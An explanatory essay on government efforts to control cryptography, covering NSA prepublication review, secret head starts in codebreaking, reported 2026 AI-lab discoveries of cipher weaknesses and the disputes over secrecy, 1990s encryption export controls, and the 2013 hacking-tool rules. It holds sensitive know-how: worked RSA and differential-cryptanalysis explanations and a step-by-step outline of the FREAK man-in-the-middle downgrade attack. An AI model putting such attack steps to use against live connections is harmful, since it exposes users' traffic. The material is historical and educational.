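Use of the system is hard to measure because authors who ignored it left no record. Some researchers sent papers to the agency as a courtesy. Open research kept growing, and the first annual Crypto conference was held in California in the summer of 1981. American physicists had accepted a similar review of fission papers in 1940, but in that case the war gave them a reason to comply and journal editors enforced the review.

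In 1989 a paper became public even though the company planning to publish it had agreed to withhold it. Xerox had sent the NSA a paper on fast software ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students for whom Hellman had spoken in 1977. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one of them passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

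### How long secret mathematics stayed ahead

Two later disclosures show the size of the government's lead. In a traditional cipher, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which they must exchange beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it.

The cipher in the MIT paper, now called RSA after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, does this with prime numbers. If the primes are 3 and 11, the public key is their product, 33, together with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver uses the two primes to work out the secret exponent, 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. In practice the primes have hundreds of digits, and the cipher is safe only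 while nobody can recover them from their product.

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, showed in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a working method, essentially RSA, in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and the MIT group described RSA the following year. GCHQ kept its own work secret until 1997.

The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers such as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM designed with advice from the NSA and the US government adopted in 1977. The attacker gets the target to encrypt pairs of messages, X and X′, that differ in chosen bits. Mixing in a secret key K flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them survives:

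(X ⊕ K) ⊕ (X′ ⊕ K) = X ⊕ X′

The operation ⊕ compares two strings of bits and marks where they differ. The attacker can therefore follow the difference through this step without knowing the key. The cipher's lookup tables then scramble the difference unevenly, so some differences come out more often than others. Over many pairs, this bias reveals parts of the key.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique of differential cryptanalysis in 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of DES, disclosed in 1994 that his team had known of it by 1974 and had chosen the tables in DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons for the design secret because they would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

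| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| A working method based on primes | 1973 | 1977 | About 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

GCHQ gained little from its lead because it did not use public-key encryption in those years. The lead in differential cryptanalysis was more useful, because it protected DES and presumably let the NSA attack ciphers whose designers did not know the method. But it also left those designers' ciphers vulnerable. FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced in 1987, turned out to be very weak against the technique. Critics also suspected for years that the NSA had sabotaged the tables in DES, which had in fact been made stronger.

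These figures come only from secrets that eventually came out, so they may understate how long a lead can last. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the most recent American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

AI companies began finding new attacks on ciphers in 2026, and at first they published them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a new family of American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, Claude Mythos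 Preview took about 60 hours to find the attack, which effectively halved the scheme's key strength. That is a severe loss because cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work.

The company also published a faster attack on a version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, shortened to seven rounds of scrambling. The full cipher has at least ten. Neither result threatened any system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

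Publication also let outsiders check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green also argued that the timing was good, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and AI could test them before everyone depended on them.

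Anthropic was more cautious with its next results, which concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It showed drafts to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing on 30 November. According to a timeline in Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a scrambled form of one paper's title on 29 November. By the next morning someone had unscrambled it. The main result was a quantum algorithm that beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The mathematician Elliot Glazer complained that weeks of secrecy had caused needless panic over a harmless result.

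### What the companies and agencies confirmed in December

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies responsible for cybersecurity announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. This news was more serious than the lattice papers and had little to do with them. The three bodies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

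Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks.

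None of these statements names the affected algorithms, but the NSA's advice to defenders contains clues. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. It did not say that anyone had broken the methods on its list, and none of them was approved for the networks in question anyway. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list that the secret might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the specialists' sense, which can mean no more than that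 an attack takes less effort than expected. Soghoian's account includes both claims, but neither is confirmed. Defensive advice can evidently point attackers towards a flaw, much as a software patch does.

### What rests on unnamed sources

The reports that the NSA tried to stop the research are less certain. Reuters reported on 6 December that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Boursorama's *La NSA américaine envisage d'imposer des restrictions aux travaux de cryptographie*, a French version of the Reuters text, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. They said Google had effectively stopped such work in November, and one of them said Anthropic had paused its own in October.

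The same two people described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies. Under these rules, staff doing sensitive cryptographic work would need government security clearances, the agency would see any significant codebreaking result first, and commercial models would be made less able to find weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become binding or who would enforce them. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) and Excélsior's *Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de EU valora restringir trabajos de criptografía* repeat the Reuters account, so they do not independently confirm it.

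The pause has somewhat better support than the proposed rules. The New York Times had already reported a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic, and VandeHei wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them had. VandeHei names no sources either, and these reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. It describes their testing in the present tense, which the news agency AFP took to mean that the tests were continuing (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). A company could stop looking for new attacks and still test what its models can do, so the accounts do not necessarily conflict.

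If the proposals became rules, they would go well beyond the 1981 scheme. Inman's NSA also wanted to see papers before publication, but authors could refuse and publish anyway. A clearance requirement would restrict the research to people on a trusted list. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to limit theoretical science, and that such a requirement would be its strictest control on cryptography since it tried to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s. The constitutional objection that Justice Department lawyers raised in 1978 would presumably come up again.

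### The arguments over secrecy

The main argument for withholding the methods is that defenders need time. A software company can often fix a bug with one patch, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cipher affects every product that uses the cipher. Replacing it means changing websites, bank cards, software updates and hardware, some of which cannot be updated remotely. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, though officials now want to go faster.

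Intelligence officials also fear, according to VandeHei, that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This is a reason to guard results closely, and perhaps to produce fewer of them. Secrecy also partly protects messages that an adversary has already copied, because the adversary cannot read them without a working attack. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later. Switching to a new cipher does not protect those copies, so they stay safe only until the adversary steals the attack or finds one of its own.

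Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of the case for secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research. People trust ciphers that have survived attacks, she argues, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers would recognise the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their joint statement, which would be somewhat inconsistent if they had paused.

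Soghoian also told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". On his blog he is as concerned that secrecy harms defenders. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised silence and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else has to plan from hints, and frightened organisations may rush the change and break important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Nobody outside the agency can answer that, but the question makes it harder for the public to trust the NSA to decide who may know.

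People who must act without the details have begun to object. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained about having to base security decisions on "whisper networks". The Block reported that Bitcoin fell more than 20% over the week, though it is impossible to say how much of that fall fuller disclosure would have prevented. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still told businesses to move quickly.

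The outside cryptographers who reviewed the lattice papers proposed the strongest practical compromise. They urged the laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort each attempt had taken. A list of failed attacks would help defenders choose a cipher without giving attackers a working method, although it would also show attackers which methods were unlikely to work.

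### Two discoveries in the same months

Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately and, by their own account, "in recent months", which suggests a much shorter head start than the sixteen-year one in differential cryptanalysis. Since two laboratories with similar models reached such results so close together, a third with a similar model could probably do so too. Researchers also developed public-key encryption independently within a few years of each other. Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had the beginnings of the idea in 1974, a year after Cocks's secret method and before Diffie and Hellman published.

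The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies have not said how far apart the discoveries were, or whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones, those may be fairly easy for any model of that strength to find. If they found different ones, there are probably more to discover, and keeping the known ones secret protects less. The two laboratories also have unusually strong models and ran similar tests on them, so they are not representative of the world's researchers, and a laboratory with weaker models might need much longer.

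The announcement may also have shortened the lead. Any laboratory that read the December statement now knows that weaknesses exist and that an AI model can find them, much as the Nth Country physicists knew that a bomb was possible. But the companies could hardly have urged the world to replace its cryptography at great expense without giving some reason. A lead of a year or two would give the companies time to move to new ciphers themselves, but it would end before the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031.

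## US export controls on encryption, 1990-2000

After 1981 the NSA could only ask researchers not to publish a cipher, but it had more influence over products. A published cipher protects nobody until someone builds it into software, and in the 1990s American companies made much of the world's software. They needed the government's permission to sell encryption abroad, and for most of the decade that permission was easy to get only for encryption the NSA could break.

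### Why encryption counted as a munition

After the Second World War, almost nobody except armies, diplomats and spies bought cipher machines, so the US government put all cryptography on the Munitions List. It stayed there long after banks and computer networks began to need it (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). Diffie, who helped invent public-key encryption, and the mathematician Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with a commercial interest in looser rules.

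A munitions licence covered a particular product and a named customer, but software companies sold through dealers and often did not know the final buyer. Getting a licence took weeks or months, often longer than a business would spend choosing a whole computer system. The dual-use rules required officials to consider foreign availability, but the arms rules did not, so officials could refuse a sale even if a Swiss firm would fill the same order the next day.

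The government controlled encryption exports mainly to protect its intelligence gathering. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court quoted a senior State Department official who said the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign targets to deny the United States information vital to its security. The official also mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers.

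Once civilians needed encryption too, officials had to separate civilian ciphers from military ones. They tried to do it by strength, which they could measure because the strength of a well-designed cipher depends on the length of its key. Diffie and Landau compare this to sorting guns by calibre, which works reasonably well for guns because people hunt with rifles and not with howitzers. But a cipher strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

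### How long it takes to try every key

A key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try keys until one of them turns the scrambled message into sense. If the attacker's machine tries *R* keys a second, the longest possible search takes

T = 2ⁿ / R

seconds, and the average search takes half that.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, showed how large *R* could be. It built a machine to attack DES, which has 56-bit keys. The machine consisted of an ordinary personal computer connected to a large array of custom chips, and it cost less than $250,000. EFF put its speed at more than 88 billion keys a second, and Rambus' *DES Key Search* gives more than 92 billion. At 90 billion, the longest search for a 56-bit key would take

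2⁵⁶ / (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other key lengths that mattered in the 1990s.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Place in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds | Easy to export from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days | Easier to export from 1997, on conditions |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years | International limit for mass-market products from 1998 |
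| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years | The government's own Clipper chip |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years | Open to most foreign buyers from 2000 |

The EFF machine found its key in only 56 hours because the key happened to turn up about a quarter of the way through the search. Six months later, the same machine and nearly 100,000 computers on the internet together broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF 1999). But a machine a billion times faster than EFF's would still need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

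EFF built the machine because US officials had claimed that governments could not read DES messages, or that breaking just one would take months on computer networks worth millions of dollars. EFF published the complete design only as a printed book, because putting the same text on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

### The 40-bit deal, PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products that used one of two RSA Data Security ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit message in about a month with the crudest method. Keys of that length therefore gave poor protection to a company's product plans, which have to stay secret for longer.

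The NSA had reason to care about how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was, because even 40-bit encryption could have caused it serious trouble if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. The agency can record every encrypted message and break the interesting ones later if only a few people encrypt, but once a large share of the world does, it can no longer tell which messages are interesting and soon runs out of storage.

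In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, showed how hard it was to keep software inside the country. He released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether he had illegally exported a munition. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did nothing to stop it. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without saying why. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book was the reason, since the government could hardly prosecute one person for releasing a text that a university press was openly selling.

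The Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption that it could still read. In early 1993 it proposed to replace DES with an 80-bit cipher on a device called the Clipper chip. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each keep half of a copy. When someone made an encrypted telephone call, the chip also sent the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the two halves, decrypt the key for the call and listen, while anyone else would have to find an 80-bit key by trial and error.

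The government made the system an official standard in February 1994, but using it was voluntary and few people did. Foreign customers had especially little reason to buy equipment whose keys the American government held.

### Executive Order 13026 and the offer of 56 bits

Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the whole policy, and the council appointed a committee of sixteen experts. The committee's 1996 report concluded that the advantages of wider use of cryptography outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that companies be able to export DES products easily and that the government relax its controls step by step without abolishing them. Opponents of the controls had expected the study to support the administration because so many committee members were former officials. Thirteen of the members received security clearances,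 so most of the committee could not be described as lacking access to secret evidence, an objection that supporters of the controls sometimes raise against critics.

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list, except for products designed specifically for military use. The practical change was limited, because the State Department officials who had handled encryption moved to Commerce with the work, and the Justice Department joined the reviews. In a memorandum published with the order, Clinton added that encryption would return to the Munitions List if a new export law from Congress made adequate controls impossible.

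The order also exempted encryption from the usual rules on foreign availability. Clinton had determined that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that nobody could debate that availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. Officials therefore did not have to answer the industry's main objection, that similar software was already available abroad.

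The Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the details in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). For two years, companies could export 56-bit products after a single technical review if they promised to develop or market products with key recovery, which let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Key recovery resembled Clipper, except that a private company could hold the keys. Exporters had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the bureau checked their progress every six months before renewing permission.

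*Encryption Items* (1998), a later rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, estimated that the paperwork took 40 hours for each plan and eight for each progress report. The rule also summarises exporters' complaints about the move to Commerce. A company with a licence for thirty countries had to apply for a new licence to add another, whereas the State Department had accepted a letter.

The scheme was in effect a trusted list of exporters, which a company joined by promising to build the key recovery products the government wanted. In September 1998, two months after EFF's machine broke DES, the administration ended the scheme early by announcing that companies could export 56-bit products without that promise.

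### Banks, insurers and online shops

By 1998 officials were also making lists of buyers. A September rule let American companies send encryption of any key length to banks and other financial institutions in listed countries. On 31 December the Federal Register (1998) published another rule, which added more kinds of buyer and created Licence Exception ENC, which still exists. Both rules excluded Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

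| Buyer | Longest key | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiaries of US companies | No limit | Internal company use only |
| Banks, other financial institutions and insurers | No limit | Listed countries and branches elsewhere; financial business, with no messages between customers |
| Health and medical bodies | No limit | Listed countries; no foreign military bodies or foreign drug and biochemical manufacturers |
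| Online merchants | No limit | Listed countries; buying and selling only; no foreign governments, and no business units that make or distribute arms |
| Most other buyers | 56 bits | Technical review of the product |

These lists sorted buyers by their business as well as their location. Banks were included early, presumably because they are regulated, keep records and answer court orders, so investigators could get the information in other ways. The health list excluded drug and biochemical manufacturers, probably because of fears about biological and chemical weapons.

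The rules allowed an online merchant to use strong encryption for orders, invoices and airline ticket sales, but not for general messages or joint research. A customer in a listed country might therefore buy a ticket with 128-bit encryption but have only 56-bit encryption for personal email, at least with an American program. Private citizens had the weakest protection under this system because they did not belong to any of the approved industries, although nobody had judged them dangerous.

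Foreign firms outside these industries could get stronger products, usually under a special licensing arrangement, if the products allowed the data to be recovered. The bureau also promised to look favourably on licences for the "strategic partners" of American companies, such as subcontractors, when the products protected an American company's information.

### The rule of January 2000

The administration still hoped to persuade other countries to keep their own controls. In December 1998 it got the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree to exempt mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. This implied that members should control products with longer keys, but none were required to. A report for the European Parliament then drew attention to ECHELON, an interception network led by the United States and Britain that targeted commercial satellite links. Many Europeans concluded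 that it was being used to steal business secrets. According to Diffie and Landau, European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed it for protection against American intelligence.

A bill to relax controls on encryption exports passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999 and was about to reach the floor. On 16 September the administration announced that it would make similar changes by regulation, which meant that officials could change the rules again without asking Congress. Diffie and Landau also point out that Vice-President Al Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

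The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users everywhere except the seven excluded countries. This general permission replaced the special lists of banks, insurers, health bodies and merchants. Companies could also sell retail products to foreign governments, but sales of most other products to them required a licence. The rule defined retail products by criteria such as being widely sold and needing little support from the seller. Anyone could publish open-source code online after telling the bureau its web address.

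A company still had to submit most new products for technical review, but could begin selling to non-government users after 30 days if it heard nothing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the principles as review before sale, reports afterwards, and a licensing process for sales to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. Officials therefore gave up control over most buyers but still learned what products existed and where some of them went.

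In June 2000 the European Union announced the end of its controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners. The United States responded in July with a change that the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put into law that autumn. The rule removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of governments for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

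Diffie and Landau give several reasons for such a quick retreat. The internet had created a huge demand for encryption. Open-source programmers around the world could add strong ciphers to an American operating system after it was exported. The American military wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and the export rules discouraged companies from making that software secure. The government had also weakened its own coalition. It publicly justified the controls by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, so its proposals came to serve police officers with court orders. The intelligence agencies needed to scan traffic secretly and in bulk, and they lost interest in defending a policy that no longer let them do so.

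### What the courts held about code as speech

While the rules were changing, three people went to court to argue that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. All three cases drew attention to how the rules treated paper and electronic copies differently.

The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which includes printed source code for several ciphers, but not a disk with the same code. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal district judge in Washington ruled for the government. The judge assumed that code was speech, but held that the government restricted it because of what it could do on a computer, not the ideas it expressed. The judge also refused to review the decision to treat the disk as a munition. An appeals court sent the case back the next year because control over encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department.

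Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish his academic paper about it, his program or his instructions in English. A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed. It held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, and that the export rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required official permission before publication. The panel found that the rules lacked most of the strict safeguards a prior restraint needs, because they gave officials boundless discretion, set no deadline for applications that reached the President, and did not let applicants appeal to a court.

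In September 1999 the full court voted to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The new export rules came out first, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but said that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But it added that courts must also weigh code's function, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish. It sent the case back to the lower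 court to consider the new rules.

*Junger* is therefore the strongest ruling that survived, but it does not settle whether the government may require a licence before someone publishes dangerous technical information. As with *The Progressive* in 1979, the dispute ended before a higher court could decide that question.

### What remains of Licence Exception ENC

Under the 2025 text of the exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, most ordinary products need no prior review. The company classifies the product itself and sends the bureau a report. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies can skip both steps for products they use internally, as can private companies headquartered in a listed country when they use American encryption to develop new products.

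More sensitive products need a formal request, usually followed by a 30-day wait. These products include high-capacity network equipment, source code that is not public, products designed for governments, and tools for breaking encryption or penetrating networks. Governments have also controlled hacking tools separately since 2013. Sellers can supply most of these products to buyers in the listed countries as soon as they file the request. Sales to government buyers elsewhere often need a licence. Sellers must also report sales of many of these products twice a year.

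Key length no longer matters much, but the special rules for network equipment apply only to keys longer than 80 bits. The NSA evidently still takes part, because the official who reviews the requests and reports is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the agency has its headquarters. The system barely affects companies that sell ordinary encrypted products, but those that sell equipment for foreign telephone networks deal with it regularly.

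### Was the software already abroad?

Critics argued that the controls could not work because foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that websites outside American jurisdiction gave away source code for most of the popular strong ciphers, and concluded that "at best, export controls are futile." The Commerce Department replied that American encryption was better on the whole, relying on a classified survey of 28 products. Officials blacked out the analysis of foreign systems in the public version.

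For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) looked for foreign products in trade magazines, on websites and through appeals on mailing lists. They found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 products used strong ciphers, most of them with keys of 112 bits or more. IDEA, a 128-bit cipher developed in Switzerland, was a popular choice. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

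Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study. The study's product count is still useful because anyone could check the list. However, a program with a million users counts the same as one with ten, so the count shows that strong encryption was available abroad but gives little indication of how many people used it.

The same study repeats a federal advisory committee's example of Brokat, a German company that offered stronger encryption for online banking than German banks could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By September 1998, when the United States created its general permission for foreign banks, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. American companies had lost sales of banking software because they could not include stronger encryption,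 a small part of the product.

### Availability and everyday use

Diffie and Landau accept that determined foreigners could get strong encryption, but think the controls worked anyway. A typical American computer company made more than half of its sales abroad. It could sell a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere, but two versions cost more and had to work together, and foreign customers would be aware that they were getting the worse one. Security is also hard to add to a finished product. Many companies therefore sold everyone the same weak encryption or left encryption out. By their account, the controls also limited strong encryption inside the United States, where Congress had never outlawed its use.

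Keeping encryption out of ordinary software would have served the intelligence agencies well. A foreign ministry that worried about the NSA could buy a Swiss cipher machine, but most people use whatever comes with their computer. If that software did not encrypt, the NSA could still read most of the world's messages and easily notice the few people who took precautions. Diffie and Landau conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

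Government research partly supports them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. It also found that American software still dominated world markets, so decisions by a few American companies affected users almost everywhere.

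It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. In a paper revised five years after the rules changed, Diffie and Landau still describe the share of the world's communications protected by encryption as minuscule. If the controls had been the main obstacle, encryption should have spread faster once they were gone. Diffie and Landau also mention other obstacles, including that encryption is difficult to build into large systems and is of little use until nearly everyone has it. The controls probably slowed mass use by some years, but nobody has a good way to separate their effect from that of the other obstacles. The benefit of the controls is just as hard to measure, because the intelligence that the NSA gained from unencrypted messages is secret.

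The two readings are compatible, since one is about whether a determined buyer could get strong encryption and the other is about whether most people had it. The controls failed to keep strong ciphers from governments and criminals who looked for them, the groups officials named when defending the policy. The controls were more effective at keeping strong encryption from people who never thought about it.

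### FREAK and Logjam, 2015

The weak encryption of the 1990s remained in software after the rules changed. The engineers who designed web encryption had given servers an "export" mode so that American servers could work with the weaker browsers that companies sold abroad. This mode used 512-bit keys when a browser and a server agreed on a secret. (These are public keys like those of RSA, which attackers break by mathematics instead of trying every value, so they have to be much longer than the keys in the table above.) Many servers still had this mode in 2015, when researchers found two ways to abuse it.

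In the FREAK attack, which researchers disclosed in March 2015, the attacker sits between the browser and the server, for example on a public wireless network.

1. The browser asks the server for a strong connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for export mode.
2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit RSA key.
3. A bug in several major browsers makes them accept the short key, although they never asked for it.
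4. The attacker splits the key into its two primes, which by then took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing time. Many servers kept the same temporary key for long periods, so the attacker could do this in advance.
5. The attacker can now read and alter everything that passes between the two.

Logjam followed in May. It used a weakness in the design of the web encryption system, so it worked even on browsers without the bug. It attacked the export version of the Diffie-Hellman method, in which both sides do calculations with a shared prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of calculations on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

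Scans of the web found that more than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK. About 8% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable to Logjam. The two figures cover different groups of sites, so they can't be compared directly. Neither attack worked if the visitor's browser refused short keys.

Without the export rules, engineers would have had little reason to create an export mode. But FREAK also needed a programming error, and site owners could have switched off the old mode at any time after 2000. The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, who had always been free to use strong encryption at home. Browser makers responded by refusing the short keys, and server owners had to turn off export mode one server at a time.

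## Export controls on hacking tools since 2013

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control some of the software used to break into computers and phones, whereas the encryption rules had restricted software that keeps intruders out. European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. Spyware secretly copies messages from a phone or computer and can switch on its microphone. France and Britain had proposed the new controls, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*.

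### What the 2013 wording covered

The members first defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes another program carry out instructions from outside. They controlled the systems and software that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. A separate entry covered equipment that searches the internet traffic of a whole city or country for particular people.

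The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* gives two reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself: each instance is different, and controlling it could have made any infected computer a potential export violation. The digital rights group Access Now thought people misunderstood the controls partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items, but researchers who understood the wording also had reason to worry.

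Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a web browser made in Norway. To prove the flaw is serious, she writes a short exploit that gets past the browser's protections and opens the computer's calculator. The exploit is harmless, but it meets the definition of intrusion software. Her notes on making it work reliably are therefore technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing them to the browser's developer is an export. Showing them to a German colleague at the next desk is a deemed export. If she also writes a tool that produces variations of the exploit for testing, that tool is software for creating intrusion software.

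An engineer at a spyware company would have the same three things. The wording described what the software did, and attackers and defenders need software that does much the same things. Published material is outside the US export rules, so the researcher could have posted her whole method online without a licence. Posting it would have been worse for the browser's users than privately emailing the people who could fix the browser.

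### The US draft rule of May 2015

The European Union put the new entries into its own law at the end of 2014. The United States published a draft rule in the Federal Register for comment in May 2015. The draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the draft covered unpublished research on vulnerabilities and exploits. It also covered products for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses.

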